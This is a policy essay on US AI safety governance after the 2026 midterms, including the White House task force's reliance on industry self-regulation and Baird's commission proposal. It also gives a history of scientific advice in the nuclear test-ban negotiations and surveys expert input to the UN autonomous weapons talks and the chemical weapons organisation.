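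The administration also defends leaving so much to the companies. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argues that the people at the labs have to accept responsibility for their systems. They can see a fault first and fix it fastest, and an official who dictated the test method might well lock in a bad one. Kupor adds that a general slowdown in the United States would not stop rival countries from advancing.

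Clayton may take self-regulation further by letting industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the model from his time as a financial regulator. American stockbrokers belong to FINRA, an industry-funded body whose examiners understand the business. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them.

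### The case against it

FINRA works because it has government backing. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. An AI company that disliked a voluntary body's ruling could leave. Microsoft and Amazon have already declined to sign the accord, with no apparent penalty.

Critics in Congress doubt that the companies would police themselves well even if they all joined. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), AP quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's argument that Huang's conduct shows why he cannot be trusted to regulate his own business. Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because it is "getting harder to understand why they're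 doing what they're doing". If she is right, even a well-meaning company may report that its controls work when they do not.

The lack of a budget makes this worse because the group can't hire researchers to repeat a company's tests or read its logs. It has to borrow people from agencies, ask companies for information, or rely on advisers such as Zuckerberg. The companies help to write the standards, choose the auditors and advise the president on what to require of their own industry, so an official who wanted a second opinion would have to look outside the process.

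The task force's closeness to the president also has a drawback. He can dismiss its leaders at any time, and he has repeatedly rejected new regulation. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, though it might still recommend some in February, since the Wall Street Journal reported that it would consider possible steps for Congress. But a finding that voluntary measures had failed would contradict the policy the group exists to carry out. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Cabinet is fiercely divided on AI and that reconciling its factions is part of the group's job. A report written to satisfy every faction may leave out the disagreements that outsiders most need to know about.

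Speed and access help more in handling an incident than in deciding what the law should be, a debate the public has some claim to hear.

### Baird's proposal for a commission

Zoë Baird published her proposal for a bipartisan commission on 23 October, eight days after the task force adopted its charter. The commission would include legislators, developers and outside experts, making it much broader than the task force. Baird wants it to answer four questions.

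Her first question is what role the federal government should have and what capabilities it needs to build. She points out that the AI testing centre does not belong to a regulator. The second is what responsibilities developers and the businesses that use their models should have, and how to enforce them. The third is about sharing information between developers and government, among government agencies, and between the United States and its allies. The fourth is which international alliances are most urgent, and she includes agreements with China.

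Michael's committee is already working on part of the third question. The first two call for legislation, which the task force can recommend but Congress would have to pass. The fourth would give a commission a reason to ask what American negotiators need to know, although Baird does not describe how the commission's answer would reach them.

She chose her precedents to show that a commission can work fast. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Markle Foundation, a private body that she then ran, convened a task force on national security and information. Within six months, the task force had drawn up a plan for intelligence agencies to share more information while protecting civil liberties. Agencies began to adopt its recommendations, and the official 9/11 Commission incorporated them over the next 20 months before they became law.

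In that example, the private group produced the six-month plan, and the official commission took much longer. An AI commission that had to find members, obtain security clearances and hear from reluctant companies might struggle to write anything useful in six months. Baird asks only for an initial report by then, and she wants Congress to require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews right away rather than wait for it.

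The two bodies could help each other. If Congress created the commission in January 2027, the task force's report would appear within its first weeks. The commissioners could ask Clayton to explain it in public and take evidence from researchers who disagreed with it. They could also examine the council's report for signs that its authors had protected their own companies.

### What Congress has done since the midterm elections

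As of early December, Congress has not created a commission or passed a law on the safety of frontier models, but pressure to act has grown. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control in January.

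Senators have not agreed on a forum for AI. Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", WFTV reports. He hoped, however, that the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

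A committee of legislators has one procedural advantage over Baird's commission, because either chamber can create a select committee of its own members by resolution, without the president's approval. A commission created by statute needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and the Democrats are 31 votes short of two-thirds in the House and 11 short in the Senate. In 2018 Congress got around such problems by putting its commission in the annual defence bill. The AI provisions that lawmakers pushed for in this year's bill in November mostly concerned chip exports to China.

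Incident reporting has better prospects than most ideas because it appears in several plans. AP lists mandatory reporting among the leading proposals in Congress, along with federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. The bill's Republican co-author has not accepted the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, also wants mandatory reporting, and wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

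In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties started their own channel, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it, the caucus plans to consult its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out the cause and brief Congress. As an informal caucus, it cannot issue subpoenas, so it will learn only what its contacts choose to tell it.

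## Scientists in the nuclear test-ban negotiations, 1958–1996

In the summer of 1958, before diplomats had begun to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, governments sent physicists and seismologists from eight countries to talks in Geneva, where they spent seven weeks working out how to check one. By contrast, a commission that advised Congress on AI would have no direct route to negotiators.

Pressure for a ban came from fallout. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Both superpowers were soon willing to discuss a ban, but the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and arrange inspection later, and the United States wanted the reverse. Technical talks looked like a way around this disagreement. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused them because he thought experts could not settle a political question,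 but he agreed in May 1958.

### The Conference of Experts

The two governments never agreed on what the conference was for. President Eisenhower had written to Khrushchev that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets took this to mean a treaty would certainly follow. The Americans wanted the experts to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

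Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how Washington sent three scientists who disagreed about a ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed it, Robert Bacher moderately favoured it, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral. Their differences reflected a dispute within the government. The president's science advisers leaned towards a ban, while the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, wanted to keep testing. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he expected the scientists would not need political guidance, and his department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The Americans had nobody of his rank to warn them what a technical agreement might commit Washington to.

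The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, which the United States set off in September 1957. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons and was the first nuclear test to keep its radioactivity underground. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded the blast. The commission, which wanted to continue testing, had thus understated how easily others could detect a test. But the Alaskan record was weak evidence, because that day's trace contained many other signals of about the same size.

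Explosions in the air or the sea were easier to identify, because they give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test can be detected at a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts knew one way to tell a test from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The experts wanted at least five stations to record this first motion clearly.

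The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650, which Fedorov called unacceptable. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events down to 5 kilotons. Each post would have about ten seismometers and 30 specialists.

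The Soviets accepted. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for the CIA's journal, Scoville (1959) describes what they conceded: 15 to 20 posts on their territory, occasional sampling flights with foreign observers on board, and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. Some of these concessions followed from evidence. When the Soviets overstated how far sound waves from a test would carry, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from real explosions, and the Soviets accepted the shorter ranges they calculated. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could secretly break. Scoville reports that every Western representative he asked had changed his mind by the end.

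The conference did not settle which unidentified events would be inspected. The West wanted to inspect all of them, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The experts reported on 21 August that a workable control system was feasible. The next day Eisenhower proposed starting negotiations on 31 October and a one-year pause in testing.

### Earthquakes that looked like explosions

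Penney's network would have failed to identify about one in ten events of 5 kilotons or more. The Soviets thought this would leave 20 unexplained events a year, and the Americans thought 100. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put this at two to eight times a month when one side might have to suspect the other of cheating.

In October 1958, just before the pause began, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series. Seismic data from two of its underground explosions, of about 5 and 20 kilotons, suggested that a given yield produced a weaker signal than the experts had assumed, so more small earthquakes produced signals of the same strength. First motion was also harder to read, because the signal had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin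 that the network would work down to about 20 kilotons, rather than the 5 estimated earlier.

Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon gave Congress a new estimate about thirty times the old one. The table separates two counts that are easy to confuse: the earthquakes a network would fail to identify and all earthquakes above a certain strength.

| Date | Source of the estimate | What it counts | Number a year |
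|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Conference of Experts | Unidentified events of 5 kilotons or more | 20 (Soviet) to 100 (American) |
| Early 1959 | Romney | Earthquakes indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, worldwide | 700 to 3,000 |
| Early 1959 | Romney | The same, in the Soviet Union and China | 100 to 500 |
| Early 1970s | Later findings | The same, in the Soviet Union and China | About zero |
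| August 1958 | Conference of Experts | All earthquakes stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 10,000 |
| Late 1959 | American delegation | The same | 25,000 |
| Late 1959 | Soviet delegation | The same | 7,400, later 3,000 |

A second problem was that an explosion could, in theory, be muffled. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation worked out how, at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who opposed a ban. An underground blast normally crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would then look like a 1-kiloton one, which Penney's network could seldom identify.

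The White House asked a panel under the scientist Lloyd Berkner to examine both problems. The panel thought muffling would probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. A country could then disguise a 50-kiloton test as a 5-kiloton one, which was still a serious problem. In the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel proposed using about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, which would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the noise. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, which would help to identify 1-kiloton events.

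Muffling was much easier to calculate than to carry out. In 1962 American engineers planned a $3.2 million cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it, even though they did not have to keep the work secret.

### The technical talks of 1959

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the Hardtack data. In November 1959 they agreed to another technical conference, and many of the same scientists met again in Geneva. This time each delegation had instructions from its government. The Americans were to update the estimates with the new data, and the Soviets were to defend the 1958 report. Fedorov told the Americans that the report was clearer than the Bible, and he treated it as binding.

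The most consequential dispute was over how to fit a line to a few data points relating an explosion's seismic magnitude, *M*, to its yield in kilotons, *Y*. Romney proposed *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviets proposed *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, a 1-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65 under the American formula and 4.2 under the Soviet one.

That gap of 0.55 explains much of the difference in the table. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a drop of 0.55 makes them about 3.5 times as common. The American count of 25,000 is 3.4 times the first Soviet count of 7,400.

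The formulas differed because the sides disagreed about which measurements to trust. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves and weakens them. Romney replied that his side used all of its data. The Soviets also criticized the American seismographs for differing slightly from those specified in 1958, although no existing instrument met the specification. Some of this was obstruction, but Riznichenko's point about distance was reasonable. By 1981, seismologists had a formula for Nevada that gave a 1-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two positions.

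Barth finds that scientists split by nationality on every disputed question, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. Bethe, who wanted a ban, joined Latter, who didn't, in presenting the theory of muffling. Bethe recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, partly because the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Fedorov asked Fisk whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent a ban. The records contain no order to the American scientists to disagree with the Soviets, and no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. The data were so limited that honest people could interpret them the way their governments hoped.

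The conference ended in December without a joint conclusion. The three delegations attached separate statements to the record and left the disagreement to the diplomats.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March on condition that both sides also paused smaller tests. American experts believed that 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons. It later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic signals better. Neither side knew that the limit would have restricted the Soviets far more tightly than the Americans. Any limit on a proxy for what it is meant to control, such as a limit on training compute, can go wrong in this way.

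The remaining dispute was over the number of inspections allowed each year in the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted 20, and the Soviets offered three. The figure of 20 came from a rule that inspecting 30% of unidentified events would deter cheating. By August 1962, better earthquake records had led American officials to expect only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. Inspecting 30% of those would have meant three to five inspections, close to the two or three that Khrushchev was offering that winter. But the Americans had by then dropped the threshold and wanted to police smaller explosions too, so they asked for eight to ten.

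By 1963 the obstacle was largely in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Teller told influential Republicans in January that accepting the Soviet terms would mean a ban without policing. Romney testified in March that muffling an explosion might weaken its signals 200-fold. President Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to seek a complete ban in Moscow and, failing that, to accept a partial one. Harriman's delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets claimed that their own seismologists were all unavailable. Within days the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, and on 25 July they signed a treaty against testing in the air, in space and under water. It had no inspection system because each country could detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

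The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

The advice that helped defeat the complete ban was badly wrong. Richards and Zavales point out that Romney overestimated the number of earthquakes worldwide and underestimated how small an event a network could detect. In the early 1960s seismologists also found a better way to identify explosions, when they noticed that earthquakes send much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions whose deeper waves are equally strong. By the late 1960s this method gave the United States the capability it had wanted in 1963, without Penney's network.

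Romney could not have known about the surface waves in 1959. But several of his uncertain estimates were wrong in the same direction, and the total error was enormous. An adviser would have helped a negotiator more by saying which numbers were likely to change with a few more years of data.

The dispute did at least lead the government to fund that data. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and the government provided the money. Scientists invite suspicion when they advise the government to spend more on their own field, but this spending built a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations and settled most of the argument, though too late for the treaty.

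### Pugwash and the stations near Semipalatinsk

Soviet and Western scientists also met as private individuals at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, to discuss nuclear weapons. (Participants in a 2026 meeting on AI at Asilomar, California, cite these conferences.) At the 1962 conference in London, three Americans and three Soviets suggested placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", inside each country. The Soviet government adopted the idea within weeks. Both governments took it seriously and exchanged lists of possible sites, but a political disagreement remained. The United States wanted at least seven stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government would accept only three.

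Contacts of this kind mattered more in the 1980s, when the Soviet leader listened to one of the scientists involved. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, travelled to London with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes the two as friends from their student days. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same.

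The Reagan administration declined. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that officials hinted the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. That October he met Velikhov in Copenhagen, and Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect explosions, saying they would need nobody's permission. But at a Moscow workshop the following May, when Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint stations, Velikhov spent the weekend seeking his government's approval.

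He and the council's chairman signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 for three stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk and others in Nevada. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) explain in their own account of these years, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, that the team chose instruments for higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because these help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The scientists also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock around each site carried seismic waves, the information that had been missing in 1960.

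Cochran admitted that the stations were not scientifically essential. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) quotes him as saying that stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect small explosions. In 1979 an array in Norway had recorded a test of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could record Soviet tests if testing resumed. The stations served mainly to show that the Soviet Union would let foreigners in, after its refusal to do so had blocked a ban in the 1960s.

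The demonstration persuaded the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to stop American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who helped to draft the measure, recalls in the Columbia Climate School's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even campaigners for a ban had thought it had no chance. He had made it reciprocal so that opponents could not call it unilateral disarmament. The Senate took six more years to agree. The law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992 halted American testing and required the government to negotiate a complete ban.

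### Exchanges with the weapons laboratories

Velikhov and his American partners also tested other official claims. US negotiators had said that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile on a ship from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection. On 5 July 1989, with Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed the cruiser *Slava* for a day, and a Soviet detector on a helicopter 70 metres away picked up neutrons from the ship's warhead. American visitors also inspected a disputed radar in Siberia, which Washington feared could direct a missile defence. They concluded that it could not, but that it was an early-warning radar in a place where a treaty forbade one. Two years after the visit, the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to dismantle the radar.

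From 1990 to 1993 Cochran, Paine, von Hippel and a Soviet diplomat organised workshops that included scientists from the weapons laboratories. These scientists knew the most about warheads but were also the most restricted in what they could disclose, so the organisers asked them how to dispose of surplus nuclear material, which they could discuss without revealing weapon designs. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, an American physicist who had written about uranium markets, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a weapons physicist and deputy minister, that the Soviet Union could dilute uranium from its warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The sales earned Russia roughly $17 billion and supplied about half the fuel for American reactors.

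Neff's idea spread quickly because the man he told was about to head the ministry that owned the uranium, and the ministry badly needed money.

Official exchanges between laboratories followed. American scientists worked with Russian counterparts from 1994 to 2005, and with Chinese ones from 1994 to 1999, on storing and guarding nuclear material and ways to verify disarmament. They agreed security rules beforehand and shared methods rather than weapon designs. These precautions mostly prevented accidental disclosure, but they could not protect the exchanges from domestic politics. The Chinese programme ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets.

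### The Group of Scientific Experts

The most lasting channel came from Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research institute. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They and the Swedish government proposed a standing group instead (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*), and the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

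Governments nominated its members, who were scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and about 25 other countries. They usually met twice a year for a week or two, with a Swedish chairman and a Norwegian scientific secretary. The conference asked them to specify a worldwide system for collecting and exchanging seismic data. It left governments to decide whether such a system would be good enough for a treaty, the question that had divided the experts in 1959.

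The Group began with what it called Level I data, which were easy to send and revealed little. Each station reported only when a signal arrived and how strong it was. Level II data were full recordings of the wave, which countries would supply on request for events of special interest. The first large trial, in 1984, used mainly Level I data and sent them over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. In August 1986, while American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data. The second trial, in 1991, included full recordings sent over high-speed links, and data centres near Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the results.

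These trials relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so countries could take part without setting off a bomb or revealing anything about their weapons. They also let the members find practical failures together, years before any country's security depended on the system.

Formal negotiations for a complete ban opened in January 1994. A year later the Group started its largest trial, with plans for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations and a prototype of a single international data centre, so the diplomats in Geneva could watch a version of the system running while they wrote its rules. They finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and built its seismic network on the Group's work. Three other networks, which detect sound in the air, detect sound in the sea and collect radioactive particles, follow the same model. *Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002) gives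 the total for the whole system as 321 stations.

The treaty is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. According to von Hippel and two fellow physicists, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has nevertheless complied with it since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of conducting small secret tests. The physicists reply that the US government has offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China.

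### Whether experts can move governments

The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of experts who share beliefs about what matters and what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. When governments are uncertain, such a community can define their interests for them. Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists and scientists did this for nuclear arms control by developing its main ideas around 1960 and spreading them to the Soviet Union. Matthijs Maas applied the argument to military AI and thinks that small groups of experts can start arms control if they organise well.

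Critics usually object that scientists succeed only when leaders already want an agreement, and that governments ask for expert advice to justify what they have decided.

The early talks are hard for both sides of this debate to explain. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a complete ban but failed to get one, so willing leaders were not enough. Experts' doubts were part of the reason. But the scientists of 1959 were not much of an epistemic community either, since they could not agree on which stations to trust. A defender of the theory can say that it predicts failure in such a case. This is fair only if one can recognise a community before knowing whether it succeeded. One reasonable test is whether scientists' positions follow their nationality. In 1959 every scientist's position on the disputed questions did. The seismologists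 who worked together in Kazakhstan and in the Group's trials did much better on this test.

The 1980s support the objection on timing. Gorbachev stopped testing almost a year before the Americans set up their instruments, and Reagan never joined him. But Gorbachev took advice from Velikhov, who had spent years discussing arms control with American physicists, so experts had some influence on what he wanted. Matthew Evangelista argues in *The paradox of state strength* (2009) that this international community of experts had considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear testing. After 1989, when political reform let its members campaign more freely, they became less effective. One explanation is that in a centralised state they had only needed to persuade the leader.

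In the United States, the scientists and their allies persuaded the House and, over six years, the Senate. The scientists did not need to persuade the president. The objection that leaders must want an agreement therefore applies to legislators too, and they are easier for outsiders to reach.

The Group of Scientific Experts determined what governments could agree on once they were willing, and it probably saved the negotiators of the 1996 treaty years. It did not cause the treaty, and its members could do little about the fact that no treaty was in sight for most of the Group's life. The Group had worked for more than 17 years before the negotiations began, whereas the experts of 1958 had seven weeks and data from one underground explosion, and new data undermined their agreement within five months.

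Others have since tried to repeat this for nuclear disarmament, where inspectors would have to confirm that a state had dismantled its warheads. VERTIC (2017), a London verification organisation, explored a scientific group for the early 2020s, modelled on the one in Geneva. In June 2024, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Brazil and Norway were still developing a proposal for one within the United Nations.

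## Scientific advice on AI in international forums

The diplomats who negotiated the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty could consult a standing group of scientists. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without such a group, so AI researchers have had to reach them through invitations, open letters and outside panels. The organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban does have its own scientific board. Two international panels assess AI but do not advise any particular negotiation. In April 2026, a conference in California brought AI companies together with nuclear and biological weapons experts.

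| Forum | Who chooses the experts | Role of company researchers | Who receives the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN autonomous weapons talks | Governments choose their delegations, and chairs and campaign groups invite speakers | Occasional speakers and signatories of letters | Delegates |
| Chemical weapons advisory board | The organisation's director-general, after consulting member states | Members of the working group on AI and invited speakers | The director-general, who advises member states |
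| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate an advisory panel, and an independent team writes | Reviewers of the draft | Policymakers in general |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN secretary-general proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | Eligible for membership in a personal capacity | The General Assembly and a yearly UN dialogue |
| Asilomar process | The organisers | Participants | Companies and governments that choose to use it |

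### How researchers reached the autonomous weapons talks

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. They began with an informal meeting in May 2014, where two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether machines could follow the laws of war. Arkin thought they might one day do so better than soldiers, while Sharkey doubted that they could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter. In April 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified about the state of the technology. These experts could answer questions at the meetings but had no part in the later drafting.

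Researchers without an invitation could write letters, as thousands did in July 2015 to call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the convention's members, who had recently created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the talks. They said many of their researchers and engineers were "eager to offer technical advice to your deliberations". The group was due to hold its first meeting on the day of the letter, but the UN had cancelled it because several governments had not paid their contributions. The members never set up a scientific body that could have accepted the offer.

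Despite its name, the group consists largely of diplomats, lawyers and military officials. A government can add a scientist to its delegation so that technical knowledge is available while delegates negotiate the wording. But the scientist then speaks for that government, as the seismologists did in Geneva in 1959.

From 2017 the German government funded the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, whose members came from several countries and from fields including robotics, computer science, law and ethics. They could work out a common position and explain it in far more detail than a letter allows, but delegates could ignore it.

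### What happened to "human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group, in 2013. AI researchers adopted it in their 2015 letter. The phrase was popular partly because it did not specify how much control was enough, but that vagueness is a weakness in a legal text.

Roboticists and computer scientists tried to define human control of weapons more exactly. Sharkey ranked weapons by how much a person does. At the top of his scale, a person deliberates about each target before starting an attack. Lower down, the machine picks the target and a person must approve it, or has only a short time to veto it. At the bottom, the machine attacks with no human involvement. The German-funded panel concluded that an operator needs enough understanding of the situation to make a judgement and some way to intervene. Engineers have to build both into the weapon,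 and commanders have to preserve them in use.

US officials disliked the word "control" and preferred the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". They argued in 2018 that what mattered was whether a weapon carried out its commander's intention, and that automation might help it do so. In 2019 the convention's members adopted eleven guiding principles, which avoided the dispute by referring to "human-machine interaction".

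The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a series of drafts in 2024 and 2025. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". They also include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

These limits are probably more useful than the phrase "context-appropriate". An engineer can build a weapon that shuts down after an hour, and a tester can check that it does, but nobody can test whether control was "context-appropriate" without first agreeing on what that means. How much credit the researchers deserve is unclear, because the Red Cross and several governments had asked for similar limits. Delegates had no body to answer factual questions, such as how many drones one operator can supervise before approval becomes a formality.

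### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023 the members asked the group to draft elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group held its last sessions under that mandate in 2026, and the matter then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva. By then, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

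Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 members can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

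After negotiating until past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed on a compromise that gives governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

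A scientific board's estimates of what the weapons could do would probably not have changed this result, because the delegates disagreed about whether to accept binding limits. Such advice may matter more in the next two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, expects the new mandate to help determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate. The Red Cross wants a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. Writing one would require deciding how often a weapon may do something unexpected, in what conditions, and how to test it. So far, a group made up mostly of diplomats is responsible for that work.

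Wan, Tefera and colleagues suggest in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that willing governments stop waiting for consensus. They cite the ban on cluster munitions, which a group of states negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after becoming frustrated with it in 2007. Those states committed to a goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. The treaty gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

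Outside researchers would find it easier to take part in a process like that, but they would mostly be advising governments that do not lead in building the weapons. The engineers familiar with the most advanced systems would tend to work for governments that stayed away.

### A permanent board for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Later that year, the member states told its director-general to set up a Scientific Advisory Board. Under the treaty text reproduced by Acts Online, the director-general consults member states and then appoints the board's members for their expertise. Members serve as individuals. The director-general can also create temporary working groups of scientists to advise on particular questions.

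The board followed AI for years before it became a political subject. It discussed applications at a workshop in 2017, recommended continued attention in 2018, held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022 and recommended close monitoring in 2023. In April 2024 the director-general met ten outside experts. AiXist (2025), a group concerned with AI and existential risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the organisations that took part. The director-general then set up a working group for 2025.

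The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, lists 15 members from 14 states. Eight worked at universities, mostly in chemistry, two at military institutions, and one at a Chinese institute for information technology. The other four were Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind, Arthur Li of the synthesis-planning software company Chemical.AI, Molly Strausbaugh of the chemical data provider CAS, and the group's chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture. Six of the 14 invited speakers also came from companies, including Google DeepMind, IBM and Nvidia.

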